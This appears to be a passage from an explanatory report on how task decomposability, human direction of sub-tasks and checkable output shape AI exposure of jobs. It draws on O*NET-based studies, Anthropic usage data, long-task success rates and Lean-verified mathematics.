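If *a* is the time a person needs to request and check the last step once, and *q* is AI's chance of success at each step, the expected human time for a chain from step *j* to step *k* is

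aₖ ÷ (qⱼ × … × qₖ)

The product in the denominator is the same one that gave 60% above. A longer chain fails more often, so it needs more attempts, but each attempt still takes only one check.

This can lead a firm to automate a step that a person does better. In an invented example, a task has three steps, and requesting and checking any step from AI takes 10 minutes. The first and third steps each take 50 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at them 95% of the time. The middle step takes 10 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds at it 80% of the time. On its own, the middle step is better done by hand, because using AI would take 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average.

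Doing the middle step by hand, however, breaks the work into three pieces, and the first and third each need their own check. The three pieces take 10.5 + 10 + 10.5, or about 31 minutes. A single chain takes 10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95), or about 14 minutes. The single chain is faster until AI's success rate on the middle step falls to about 36%.

To find the best arrangement for a whole job, Demirer and colleagues work through the steps in order. Let C(k) be the least time needed for the first *k* steps and *m* the time step *k* takes by hand. Then C(k) is the smaller of two quantities:

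- C(k − 1) + mₖ, if a person does step *k* by hand;
- the lowest value of C(j) + aₖ ÷ (qⱼ₊₁ × … × qₖ) over all earlier points *j*, if step *k* ends a chain that starts just after step *j*.

The best arrangement depends on the order of the steps as well as how many of them suit AI. In one of the paper's examples, each step takes 5 units of time to do by hand, or 1 unit to request from AI and check. AI always succeeds at half the steps and succeeds at the other half 10% of the time. With ten steps, the job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 if the easy steps come first and form one chain. An index that averages task scores would give both jobs the same exposure.

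A lecturer, for example, can hand over background research, slides and examples to AI in one block and check the finished slides. A tutor needs similar material in small pieces between a student's questions, and so gains less from a chain.

The model also implies that a small improvement in AI can suddenly change how people do a job. In another example, a short, difficult step that needs a skilled worker comes before a long, easy one. As AI improves, the firm first uses it only for the easy step, and costs fall slowly. Past a threshold, the firm has AI do both steps in a chain under a single low-skilled worker, and costs fall much faster. At that threshold, AI succeeds at the difficult step only about a fifth of the time, but retrying costs the firm little enough to make up for the failures.

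That last result depends on the strong assumption that the low-skilled worker will notice, from the final output alone, every failure in a step they couldn't have done themselves. In the data scientist's case, checking the report would have to take no longer when AI also chose the data, and still reveal whether it chose the wrong data. If the check misses such errors, the firm saves time by accepting bad work, and the model leaves out the cost of that work.

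### Three tests of the chain model

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on roughly 18,000 O*NET tasks in 872 occupations, treating each task as a step. Their results therefore concern how tasks are arranged within an occupation and offer little evidence about steps within a single task. They used the 2023 human exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues, and counted 2,347 tasks as done with AI based on records of Claude use. O*NET doesn't give the order people do tasks in, so they had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence. When they tried ten other prompts, about 80% of task pairs came out in the same order on average.

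The model predicts that tasks done with AI should appear next to each other. The average run of such tasks was 1.45 tasks long, well above the averages from 1,000 random reshufflings of the task order or the labels. Still, an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs contained only one task.

Another prediction is that people use AI less when a job's exposed tasks are scattered. To measure scatter, the researchers merged each run of neighboring exposed tasks into one, then divided the number of tasks left by the original number. A job with five tasks, two of them exposed and adjacent, scores 4/5 = 0.8. When both E1 and E2 tasks counted as exposed, jobs that scored 0.1 higher had a share of tasks done with AI that was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the share of E1 tasks.

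This result supports the model less than it appears to, because the adjustment leaves out E2 tasks. A job with many E2 tasks will have more exposed tasks next to each other even if the order is random, and therefore a lower scatter score. The result may partly mean that people use AI more in jobs with more E2 tasks. When the researchers counted only E1 tasks in the scatter score as well, they found no clear relationship. They attribute this to the small number of E1 tasks, which make up 14% of the total and rarely form runs.

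The third test gives the best evidence. It compares tasks in different occupations that share the same O*NET detailed work activity. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or just after it was. Comparing only tasks within the same activity reduced this to 4 or 5 points, which is still sizable given that about 13% of all tasks in the data were done with AI. Tasks two places away made no difference in that comparison. If the pattern arose only because some occupations use AI for everything, those more distant tasks should have mattered too.

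A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5-mini put similar tasks side by side, such as two kinds of writing, and people who use AI for one would probably use it for the other. The Claude data also don't show whether AI did neighboring tasks in one go or somebody checked the work in between. Demirer and colleagues don't claim the relationships are causal.

### What happens when researchers split O*NET's tasks

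A single label for a whole O*NET statement can hide the part that AI could do, as with the bookkeeper's bank deposit. Two 2026 studies split the statements before rating them.

Dominski and colleagues had a language model split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 sub-tasks, about five for each task, and estimate how much of the task's time each one takes. Three other small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then rated every sub-task. A task's exposure on a scale of 0 to 100 is

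E = [A + B + (100 − C)] ÷ 3

A is the percentage of time AI could save. B is the percentage of the task AI could complete to a professional standard without a person. C is the percentage of the task on which people keep an advantage, for example because it requires physical presence or legal authority. All three are averages over the sub-tasks, weighted by time.

Rating the same tasks whole gave lower and coarser scores, though the ranking of tasks was similar. One likely reason is that splitting a task allows partial credit. If AI could do everything in a tax return except talk to the client and authorize the submission, and those two steps take 30% of the time, B is 70. A yes-or-no rating of the whole return would have to be no. Splitting therefore raises measured exposure even though AI can do the same work either way and a person still has to finish the return.

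Ratings of individual steps don't clearly predict AI use better than ratings of whole tasks. Across 141 occupations, the rise in step-based exposure from the period before chatbots to the arrival of AI agents has a correlation of 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI. The correlation is 0.73 for the 2023 zeta scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which are based on whole tasks. One version of the step-based measure reaches 0.77, but it counts only the increase from chatbots to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

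Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split tasks more cautiously. They used O*NET's links between tasks and detailed work activities to turn 18,796 tasks into 23,850 task-activity pairs, or only about 1.3 pairs per task, since most tasks link to a single activity. Three language models rated each pair on separate five-level scales for reasoning, physical work and regulation. If the models disagreed about a pair, each rated it again with the others' anonymized reasoning as input.

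| Level | Cognitive | Physical | Regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What to do is obvious | Entirely digital | No restriction |
| 1 | A complete procedure exists | Sensing or moving around, without handling objects | Customers expect a certain kind of person |
| 2 | Judgment between reasonable options | Handling objects in a controlled workspace | Professional standards require credentials |
| 3 | Expert judgment | Handling objects in unpredictable surroundings | The law reserves the act for licensed people |
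| 4 | Creating knowledge that others can use | Perceiving, moving and handling objects under time pressure | The act requires a person by definition, as sworn testimony does |

The regulatory scale measures whether rules prevent a professional from using AI, not whether they prevent AI from replacing the professional. A licensing law may not prevent a doctor from using AI to help interpret a scan, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis.

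The split matters for a task like diagnosing and repairing a heating system. The diagnosis is level 2 on the cognitive scale and level 0 on the physical scale, while the repair is level 1 on the cognitive scale and level 3 on the physical scale. AI might greatly speed up the diagnosis but barely help with the repair.

The split works less well for a chiropractor's diagnosis, which O*NET's links divide into gathering information from patient histories, examining the patient, and diagnosing the condition. The models gave examining and diagnosing identical ratings, including level 3 for physical work. Diagnosing is mostly reasoning about the findings, so its rating seems to include the physical work of the examination.

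Both studies show more clearly which parts of a task are exposed to AI, but they don't test whether decomposable tasks are more exposed. The researchers split the task statements without rating how naturally each one divides into steps.

### Rating decomposability directly

A 2026 preprint, *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, rates how fully tasks can be broken into steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored all 18,796 O*NET tasks from 0 to 5 on five dimensions, including "workflow composability", which ranges from tasks that can't be broken into discrete steps to tasks that divide fully into "discrete, verifiable sub-steps".

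The word "verifiable" in the prompt mixes decomposability with checkable output. This may not matter much, since scores from a reworded prompt without the word correlated at 0.78 with the originals on a sample of 100 tasks. The prompt's framing is a more serious problem. It begins by describing all five dimensions as concerning whether an AI agent could do the task end to end, so the model may give a high decomposability score to any task that seems easy to automate.

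The preprint also averages the decomposability score with three others to make a composite exposure score, which builds in the assumption that decomposable tasks are more exposed. But it also reports informative figures on how the separate scores relate to other measures.

Scores for decomposability and for how little judgment a task needs are almost uncorrelated (−0.03), which supports treating decomposable and routine as different properties. Decomposability has a correlation of 0.68 with the exposure index that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, probably because tasks with clear steps also tend to be done on a computer. The score for digital work has a correlation of 0.91 with the same index. Among equally digital occupations, the published correlations imply a weak negative relationship between decomposability and exposure, of about −0.3.

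That negative figure doesn't show that clear steps make a task harder for AI. The index by Felten and colleagues gives higher scores to jobs that need reasoning and language, and the preprint's results suggest that, among equally digital occupations, those with more decomposable tasks require less preparation. Records of AI use would be a better test. The preprint's supplementary tables report a correlation of 0.57 between Claude use and the score for digital work, but they don't compare Claude use with decomposability.

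### Agents that plan their own steps

The case for decomposability assumes that somebody has to find the steps before AI can follow them, but an AI agent can find them itself. If asked to reconcile the March accounts, an agent can list the steps, open the files, match the payments and try again if the totals differ. Agents therefore reduce the need for written steps, as machine learning had already done for written rules.

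The ratings in Dominski and colleagues' study reflect this change. The researchers had the models rate the same sub-tasks for four stages of AI, and mean exposure across occupations rose from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The rating for completing work without a person rose most at the agent stage. These ratings are language models' estimates based on descriptions of each stage, and the three models' estimates differed most on how much agents add.

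An agent can still get its plan or its steps wrong. If it tests its work along the way, it gets some of the benefit of checking each step. But a model that checks its own output may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, as in the lower rows of the table on errors.

If errors build up from step to step, AI should do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, examined this with about 12,000 examples of tasks that involve text. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long an example would take a person and judged whether AI's answer was usable without edits. The analysis fits the equation

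log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Mertens and colleagues offer one way to interpret the slope β. A longer task may contain more steps that depend on each other, and AI succeeds if it gets through all of them before its first fatal mistake. In that case

β = −γ ÷ σ

where γ describes how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with task time, and σ describes how much the number of steps AI can get through varies from one attempt to the next. A slope close to zero could mean that long tasks have few dependent steps, but it could also mean that AI's performance is erratic. The slope alone can't show which.

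The estimated β is −0.27, which implies that if AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, it succeeds at about 53% of ten-hour tasks. If a ten-hour task were simply ten one-hour tasks in a row, with independent errors and no checks, AI would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.6¹⁰).

The slope also varied by type of work. It was −0.34 in architecture and engineering, −0.29 in computing and −0.14 in office support, and in about half the job families it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

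However, the test was easier than most long tasks. Each model received a short description with all the information it needed and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. It didn't have to find files, use software or wait for a colleague's reply, which would create many of the dependent steps. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the limit was probably not a problem for most tasks. But the newest model dates from August 2025, before the widespread use of agents at work, which Dominski and colleagues say began in January 2026.

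Success falls much faster with task length in tests of research and software tasks by METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own. Mertens and colleagues report a slope of −1.08 in METR's 2025 data. At that slope, a 60% success rate on one-hour tasks would fall to 34% on ten-hour tasks. They found that neither METR's shortest tasks nor plausible errors in their own time estimates could explain most of the difference.

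The length of tasks AI can handle has still grown quickly. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 estimate by METR that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. Mertens and colleagues get a doubling time of 2.7 months from their own data, but they prefer to measure progress by success rates. When success rates hardly depend on task length, a small improvement in them makes the length AI can handle appear to grow enormously.

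They think the slopes may differ mainly because the kinds of task differ. METR's tasks include implementing a known algorithm, which is about as easy to write out in steps as any task, but one wrong line can make the whole program fail, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph may still be usable. AI performance may therefore fall more with added length on some highly decomposable tasks than on loosely structured ones, unless something tests the work along the way.

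## What does human direction of sub-tasks predict?

A person who checks AI's work between steps is already directing it in a small way. In full direction, the person also decides how to divide the work and which parts to give to AI. Human direction makes AI useful for many tasks that it can't finish alone, but it is a poor predictor of which tasks people will keep doing. People direct the same kind of task closely in one product and hardly at all in another, and they can often automate the parts they can specify clearly for AI.

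### Handing over part of a task

A task has human-directed sub-tasks if a person can divide the work, specify a part, hand it to AI, and fit the result back into the whole. A scientist writing a grant application might decide what to study, then have AI shorten the abstract and draft a section on earlier research.

Any of these stages can go wrong. The research plan and the budget may depend on each other so closely that it makes no sense to separate them. The scientist may not know what the section on earlier research should cover until they see a draft. The draft may also use terms differently from the rest of the application.

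Handing over a part saves time only if

time to specify + time to check + time to fit in < time to do it by hand

Suppose justifying the budget takes the scientist 40 minutes by hand. If it takes 10 minutes to explain the job to AI, 10 to check the draft and 5 to fit it in, the scientist saves 15 minutes. But if the scientist also has to explain why the laboratory needs a second technician, the explanation might take 30 minutes, and using AI would be slower. A colleague who already had those reasons in writing would still save time.

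### Does the property belong to the task?

Human direction of sub-tasks is arguably a property of the task. A mediator can have AI summarize each side's documents before a meeting, but can't easily hand over ten minutes in the middle of the meeting, because everything afterwards depends on what happened in those minutes, and better software would not change that.

Some indirect evidence comes from remote work. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 study of US job postings in which a 10-percentage-point shift to remote work during the pandemic predicted a later 0.4-point rise in mentions of AI. They suggest that remote work made firms split up jobs and write down what colleagues used to pick up in person, which also made the work easier to delegate to AI. The effect is small, and a simpler explanation is that the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs generative AI can help with. But if Steele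 and Cruz are right, the property depends on how a firm has arranged a task as well as on the task itself.

There is a stronger case that human direction describes how people use AI. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, with ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for people who don't program. People make similar requests for blog posts in both settings, but the median session that produces one has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork and a single human prompt in Claude Code.

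A classifier also rated, from 1 to 5, how much decision-making people left to Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used Sonnet, a less powerful model.

People who choose Claude Code may be more inclined to delegate, so the product may not cause the whole difference. A single prompt containing a detailed brief may also involve more direction than 13 rounds of small corrections. In either case, the amount of direction still depends on something that no O*NET task statement describes.

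Direction also varies with the user. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a task with a simple instruction. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users went back and forth with Claude more, although it had earlier expected them to automate more. Experience may not be the cause, because these users also bring different tasks and are the ones who chose to keep using Claude. In the June data, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men after adjusting for occupation.

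Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams, rather than workers, usually decide which tasks to expose to AI and how far to automate them.

Whether a task has parts that someone could hand over depends on the task and on how an employer has organized it. Most of the available data measure only how closely a person directs those parts, which depends on how that person uses AI.

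### Five ways of using Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use that began in February 2025, sorts conversations into five patterns. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) defines them as follows and groups the first two as automation and the other three as augmentation.

- Directive: the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
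- Feedback loop: the user has Claude do a task and gives it feedback as needed.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude work on a task together over several rounds.
- Validation: the user asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work.
- Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation.

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart because both can take many rounds. Asking Claude to edit an e-mail and then to make it more casual is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation. If the user also rewrote a paragraph between requests, that would probably be task iteration.

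Empirical Economics of AI, a research catalogue, gives the first report's split as 57% augmentation and 43% automation. Anthropic's later reports give those initial shares as 56% and 41%, probably because they allow for conversations that fit none of the five patterns. The shares for Claude's consumer product have both risen and fallen since then.

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
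|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – |

In August 2025, people appeared to be starting to hand over whole tasks, but three months later more than half of that shift had reversed. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, encouraged people to collaborate. It also switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, though it says such changes usually have modest effects. Four samples of about a week each are too few to establish a trend.

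Programmatic use, in which a company's own software sends the requests, looks very different. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses followed an automation pattern. The share was about three-quarters in November, and 64% of requests were directive. In February 2026 automation "decreased sharply" in this traffic while augmentation rose only slightly, which implies that more requests fit none of the five patterns. One likely reason is the growth of Claude Code, which splits a programming job into many small requests that the classifier labels one by one. Such a request may contain no message from a person, which makes it hard to tell whether the person was collaborating.

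Anthropic analyzes each programmatic request with its response, without linking it to earlier requests. An employee who goes back and forth with Claude through a company's software could therefore look like several people each giving one instruction.

The labels also describe conversations, which can cover much less than a whole task. When the scientist asks Claude to shorten the abstract, the conversation is directive and counts as automation, even though the scientist is directing the application as a whole. Anthropic gives the similar example of translating one paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions. The logs end when the conversation does, so they don't record whether the user then rewrote the result, used it unchanged or threw it away. Observed exposure has the same weakness because it gives automated use twice the weight of augmented use.

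### How much human involvement do tasks need?

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers and AI experts about this directly. The Stanford researchers started with 2,131 O*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month and kept the 844 tasks in the 104 occupations where they could find at least ten workers. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks they knew from their own jobs, and 52 experts rated the same tasks according to what AI agents could then do.

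The ratings use a five-level Human Agency Scale.

- H1: AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: AI and a person work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and her co-authors treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and the rest as suited to augmentation, although only H1 is strictly end-to-end automation. The scale measures how much a person is involved, so it doesn't capture whether the work can be divided into sub-tasks. Two people could each do an H3 task with AI, one by handing over separate parts and the other in one long conversation.

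Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks, while random choices among five levels would match 20% of the time. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower level for about a quarter. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. Five of the ten occupations with the largest disagreements were among those 16.

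Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of involvement workers want. But the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who overestimates the need for human help would choose a high level without wanting it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in what workers and experts know about AI rather than what workers want. The experts also didn't agree closely with each other, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

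Workers also rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them completely. The average rating was above the middle of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting this was to free up time for more valuable work. Many workers would therefore be glad to hand over whole tasks, even though they think AI needs to work with a person on most tasks.

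### Do people want to keep the exposed tasks?

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, the paper that names the three properties, mainly studies how workers experience the tasks that are exposed to AI. Ranjit and colleagues started with O*NET's 18,796 tasks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out tasks that people can do on a computer in occupations that mostly involve computers. The model sometimes dropped nurses and teachers, so the researchers exempted 427 occupations from the filter. This left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

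Through the survey platform Prolific, 202 workers rated 171 of the 10,131 tasks, covering 22 occupations, on 33 questions about meaning, such as whether the task gives them freedom or helps them build relationships. These workers and 197 developers also answered questions about how an AI system should behave. GPT-4o then rated all 10,131 tasks in the role of a worker or developer in each occupation.

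Ranjit and her co-authors used a patent-based index to identify exposed tasks. Among computer tasks, they compared 3,179 that were likely to be exposed with 2,349 that were not. The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. They conclude that the main danger may be "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

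The finding about creativity is the weakest, because it was the only one of the seven differences that did not hold up when the researchers repeated the analysis with human ratings alone. The check on GPT-4o also offers limited reassurance. Adding its ratings to the workers' raised a measure of agreement by 0.108, from 0.634 to 0.742. Adding the same ratings in shuffled order raised it by 0.079, about three-quarters as much, so most of the improvement would have appeared even if the model's ratings had nothing to do with the tasks.

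These results concern how tasks feel, so they don't directly show which ones people want to keep. Ranjit and colleagues draw that link from earlier research in which workers preferred to keep meaningful tasks and those that involve judgment, coordination or dealing with other people. The Stanford survey partly supports it. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28. A designer may enjoy laying out a page and still be happy for AI to do it when a deadline is close.

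Workers and developers also wanted different things from AI. The largest gap was in manner, with workers preferring straightforward systems and developers aiming for polite ones. Ranjit and colleagues propose tools that let workers switch AI on or off for each stage of a job, such as brainstorming or polishing, and that ask for the worker's own ideas before producing a draft. Designers could then choose whether to build human direction into a tool.

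### Does direction lead to augmentation?

The usual argument, that AI augments a task when a person directs its parts, is true by definition because that person is still involved in the task. No data could contradict it, so it isn't a prediction. To make and test a prediction, researchers would have to rate how easily people can divide a task, then see whether AI later augments or automates it. None of the studies above does this.

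People can easily divide programming into functions, tests and bug fixes, but the experts in 2025 put computer programmers mainly at H1 on the Human Agency Scale. If divisible work led to augmentation, they should rank higher. The experts put information technology project managers, whose job is largely to divide up and assign work, mainly at H4. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks also rose by 14% in Claude's programmatic traffic, where automation is more common, and fell by 18% in chat.

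A plausible reason for this is that directing AI through a sub-task can produce the instructions needed to automate it. Suppose an office worker pastes invoices into a chat window and asks AI to extract the amounts. Once the instructions work well, the company can put them into a program that sends every invoice to AI as it arrives, and the worker is no longer needed for that part. The larger task of paying suppliers may still need a person, so the same change automates a sub-task and augments the task that contains it.

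Chat data don't show a steady move in this direction, since augmentation was nearly as common in February 2026 as at the start of 2025. That may be partly because the work most suited to automation has moved elsewhere. Programming is also only one case, and an unusual one, because its results are easier to test than those of most office work.

Human direction therefore predicts that AI will augment a whole task for now, if AI can do some parts and a person must still assemble them. It doesn't predict that the parts will stay under human direction.

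### Agents that divide the work themselves

The definition of human-directed sub-tasks assumes that a person divides up the task. When an AI agent plans its own steps, the person directs the overall task but not the sub-tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Good direction thus seems to reduce how often a person has to step in, though experts may also bring jobs that suit long instructions.

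A person who directs many agents sets goals and looks into problems, but can't be said to control each part of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which the study calls "meta-work".

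Anthropic sells these agents and has built its own work around them, so Wilmers and colleagues offer the company only as a possible leading indicator. Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, published in November 2026 as *Working with AI* (also the title of Microsoft's Copilot study), suggest that other firms are changing how they divide work too. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. As Anthropic customers, though, these firms are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

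As with explicit steps, agents make this property less necessary for exposure. A task can become exposed even if the person doing it doesn't know how to split it into sub-tasks.

### When a person has to answer for the result

Some tasks need a person involved regardless of what AI can do, because a law, a professional rule or a client requires someone to be accountable. Ranjit and colleagues describe clinicians who use AI to do a first reading of medical images and to draft reports, which a human then reviews and signs. Professionals in such fields keep final responsibility even where exposure is high.

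Accountability and direction can each exist without the other. Software could draft a report as soon as a scan arrives, and the doctor who signs it would not have specified any part of the work. Someone who writes a hobby blog with AI may direct every paragraph, though nobody requires them to. A signature requirement therefore makes augmentation likely even for a task that can't be divided, and it can stay in force after AI can do the task without help. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use a separate scale for regulation, which avoids mixing such rules with the difficulty of the work.

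The requirement may also protect very little human work. Suppose a doctor takes 15 minutes to write a report but only 3 minutes to review and sign an AI draft. The report isn't usable without the signature, so the task still counts as augmented, even though the doctor's time has fallen by 80%. It would also count as augmented if the doctor signed without reading the draft, which would take even less time.

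Ranjit and colleagues recommend that organizations log whether AI suggested, drafted or carried out each piece of work, and who made the final decision. With those logs and a record of who divided up the task, researchers could distinguish human direction of the work from final approval, which they can't do with conversation data.

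## Does a checkable output make a task more exposed?

Checkable output makes AI more useful for a task, because people can verify the result with little effort and developers can train models on attempts that a program scores. But a task can be exposed without it. How long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand matters more. For example, a person can often judge a draft letter in a minute without any rule for what makes a letter good.

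### Five kinds of check

A task has checkable output if someone can judge the result against clear rules, tests or a known right answer. The table ranks five kinds of check, starting with the one that is easiest to repeat and most reliable when someone has to decide whether to use the result.

| Check | Example | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem written so that a computer can check every step | Computer time, plus people's time to confirm the statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
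| Automated test | Code run on prepared cases | Seconds, once someone has written the tests | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Comparison with a record | A ledger against a bank statement | Minutes, or less with software | Errors that cancel out or that the record shares |
| Expert judgment | An editor reading an article | Minutes to days of skilled time | Whatever the expert overlooks |
| Later outcome | An investment's return after ten years | Little effort, but a long wait | The difference between good work and luck |

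The order of reliability is rough, since a bank's records may be more reliable than a programmer's hasty tests. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proofs, tests and records all fit the definition of checkable output. Expert judgment fits it only when experts share a clear standard, and a result that won't be known for ten years can't help anyone decide today.

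A result that someone can inspect may still be hard to check. For example, two executives may read the same strategy memo and disagree about whether it is good. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used a language model to score about 10,000 computer-based tasks from 1 to 10. The median score was 8 for whether a task produces a concrete result that someone could grade separately from the process. The median for verification was 5, where a 10 means that a program can determine whether the result is correct.

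### How checking time limits the saving

Suppose a person needs *h* minutes to do a task by hand. With AI, producing a result takes *g* minutes and checking it takes *v*. The result is right with probability *p*, and if it is wrong, the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

g + v + (1 − p) × h

AI saves time if this is less than *h*, which means

p > (g + v) ÷ h

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed only if AI at least halves the time. For that, the expected time can be no more than h ÷ 2, so

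p ≥ ½ + (g + v) ÷ h

For a task that takes an hour by hand and two minutes to generate, the required success rates are as follows.

| Checking time | To save any time | To halve the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 5% | At least 55% |
| 10 minutes | Over 20% | At least 70% |
| 28 minutes | Over 50% | 100% |
| 40 minutes | Over 70% | Impossible |

If AI gets 80% of these tasks right, the average task takes 24 minutes with a 10-minute check and 42 minutes with a 28-minute check. Only the task with the shorter check meets the cutoff for exposure, although AI is equally good at both. Once checking takes more than 28 minutes, no improvement in AI can halve the time unless the person leaves some results unchecked.

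The formula assumes that checking catches every error. Suppose AI is right 70% of the time and the 10-minute check misses a fifth of the errors. Then 6% of the finished results are wrong. The average recorded time falls from 30 minutes to about 26, because the person redoes fewer tasks, so the careless check appears to save time. But if each missed error later takes ten hours to fix, the misses add an average of 36 minutes per task. The total of about 62 minutes is longer than doing everything by hand, at least if the person makes no mistakes.

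Checking every result can also stop being worthwhile. If a perfect check takes 10 minutes and an undetected error takes up the same ten hours, skipping the check saves time on average once AI is right more than about 98% of the time. Checkability then matters less for everyday use, but people still have to check at least a sample of AI's work to know that it is right that often.

### Training on answers that a program can score

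Checkability also affects how good AI becomes at a task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives a model many problems and has a program score each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. No person has to grade the work, so the number of practice attempts depends mainly on how much computing the developer can afford. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* adds that a model trained this way can in principle become better at the task than the best people.

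Developers can also train models on work that no program can score directly. They can ask people which of two answers is better, or have another model grade an answer against a list of criteria, such as whether a letter answers the customer's question. But human grading is slow and expensive, and a grading model can make mistakes.

Training a model also requires an environment where it can practice the task. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites reports of startups that build simulated workplaces with an e-mail inbox, coding tools and a web browser. Each simulation costs money to build, no matter how many people do the task, so developers may ignore a task that few people do, even if its output is checkable.

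A task can be easy to train on but hard for a user to check. A developer could train a model on old medical cases in which later tests confirmed the diagnosis, but a doctor with a new patient has no confirmed answer to check the model's diagnosis against. The opposite also happens. Someone choosing a birthday poem for a friend knows at once which one they like, but a developer can't write a program that reliably predicts that choice.

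### Is progress faster where answers can be scored?

Mathematics, which has the best checks of any field, progressed very fast in 2026. Much of the work used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. This was the last unfinished item on a list of 100 theorems that mathematicians had used as a challenge for about 20 years. The blogger had been working on a Lean proof of the same theorem.

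In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is the best example of the pace. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had found a new related result but couldn't resolve the hypothesis itself, and a proof followed in November.

These achievements fit the idea that scored answers speed up progress, but other factors could also explain them. Mathematics is almost entirely text, needs no physical work, and doesn't depend on a company's private files or a customer's mood. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into it. A proper test would compare tasks that are alike in these respects but differ in whether a program can score the answer.

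Progress is also easier to see where answers can be scored. If AI wrote much better condolence letters this year than last, public benchmarks might not record it. AI has improved at some work that people have to grade, including the text-based tasks in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Scored answers probably do speed up progress, but the evidence can't show by how much.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

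In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude by guiding its approach. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean source code, without a paper.

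The code had about 17 million lines. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to read it. Yet mathematicians could be confident in the proof by the next day, when Lean's users and developers certified it as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had vetted it.
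- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this successfully.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

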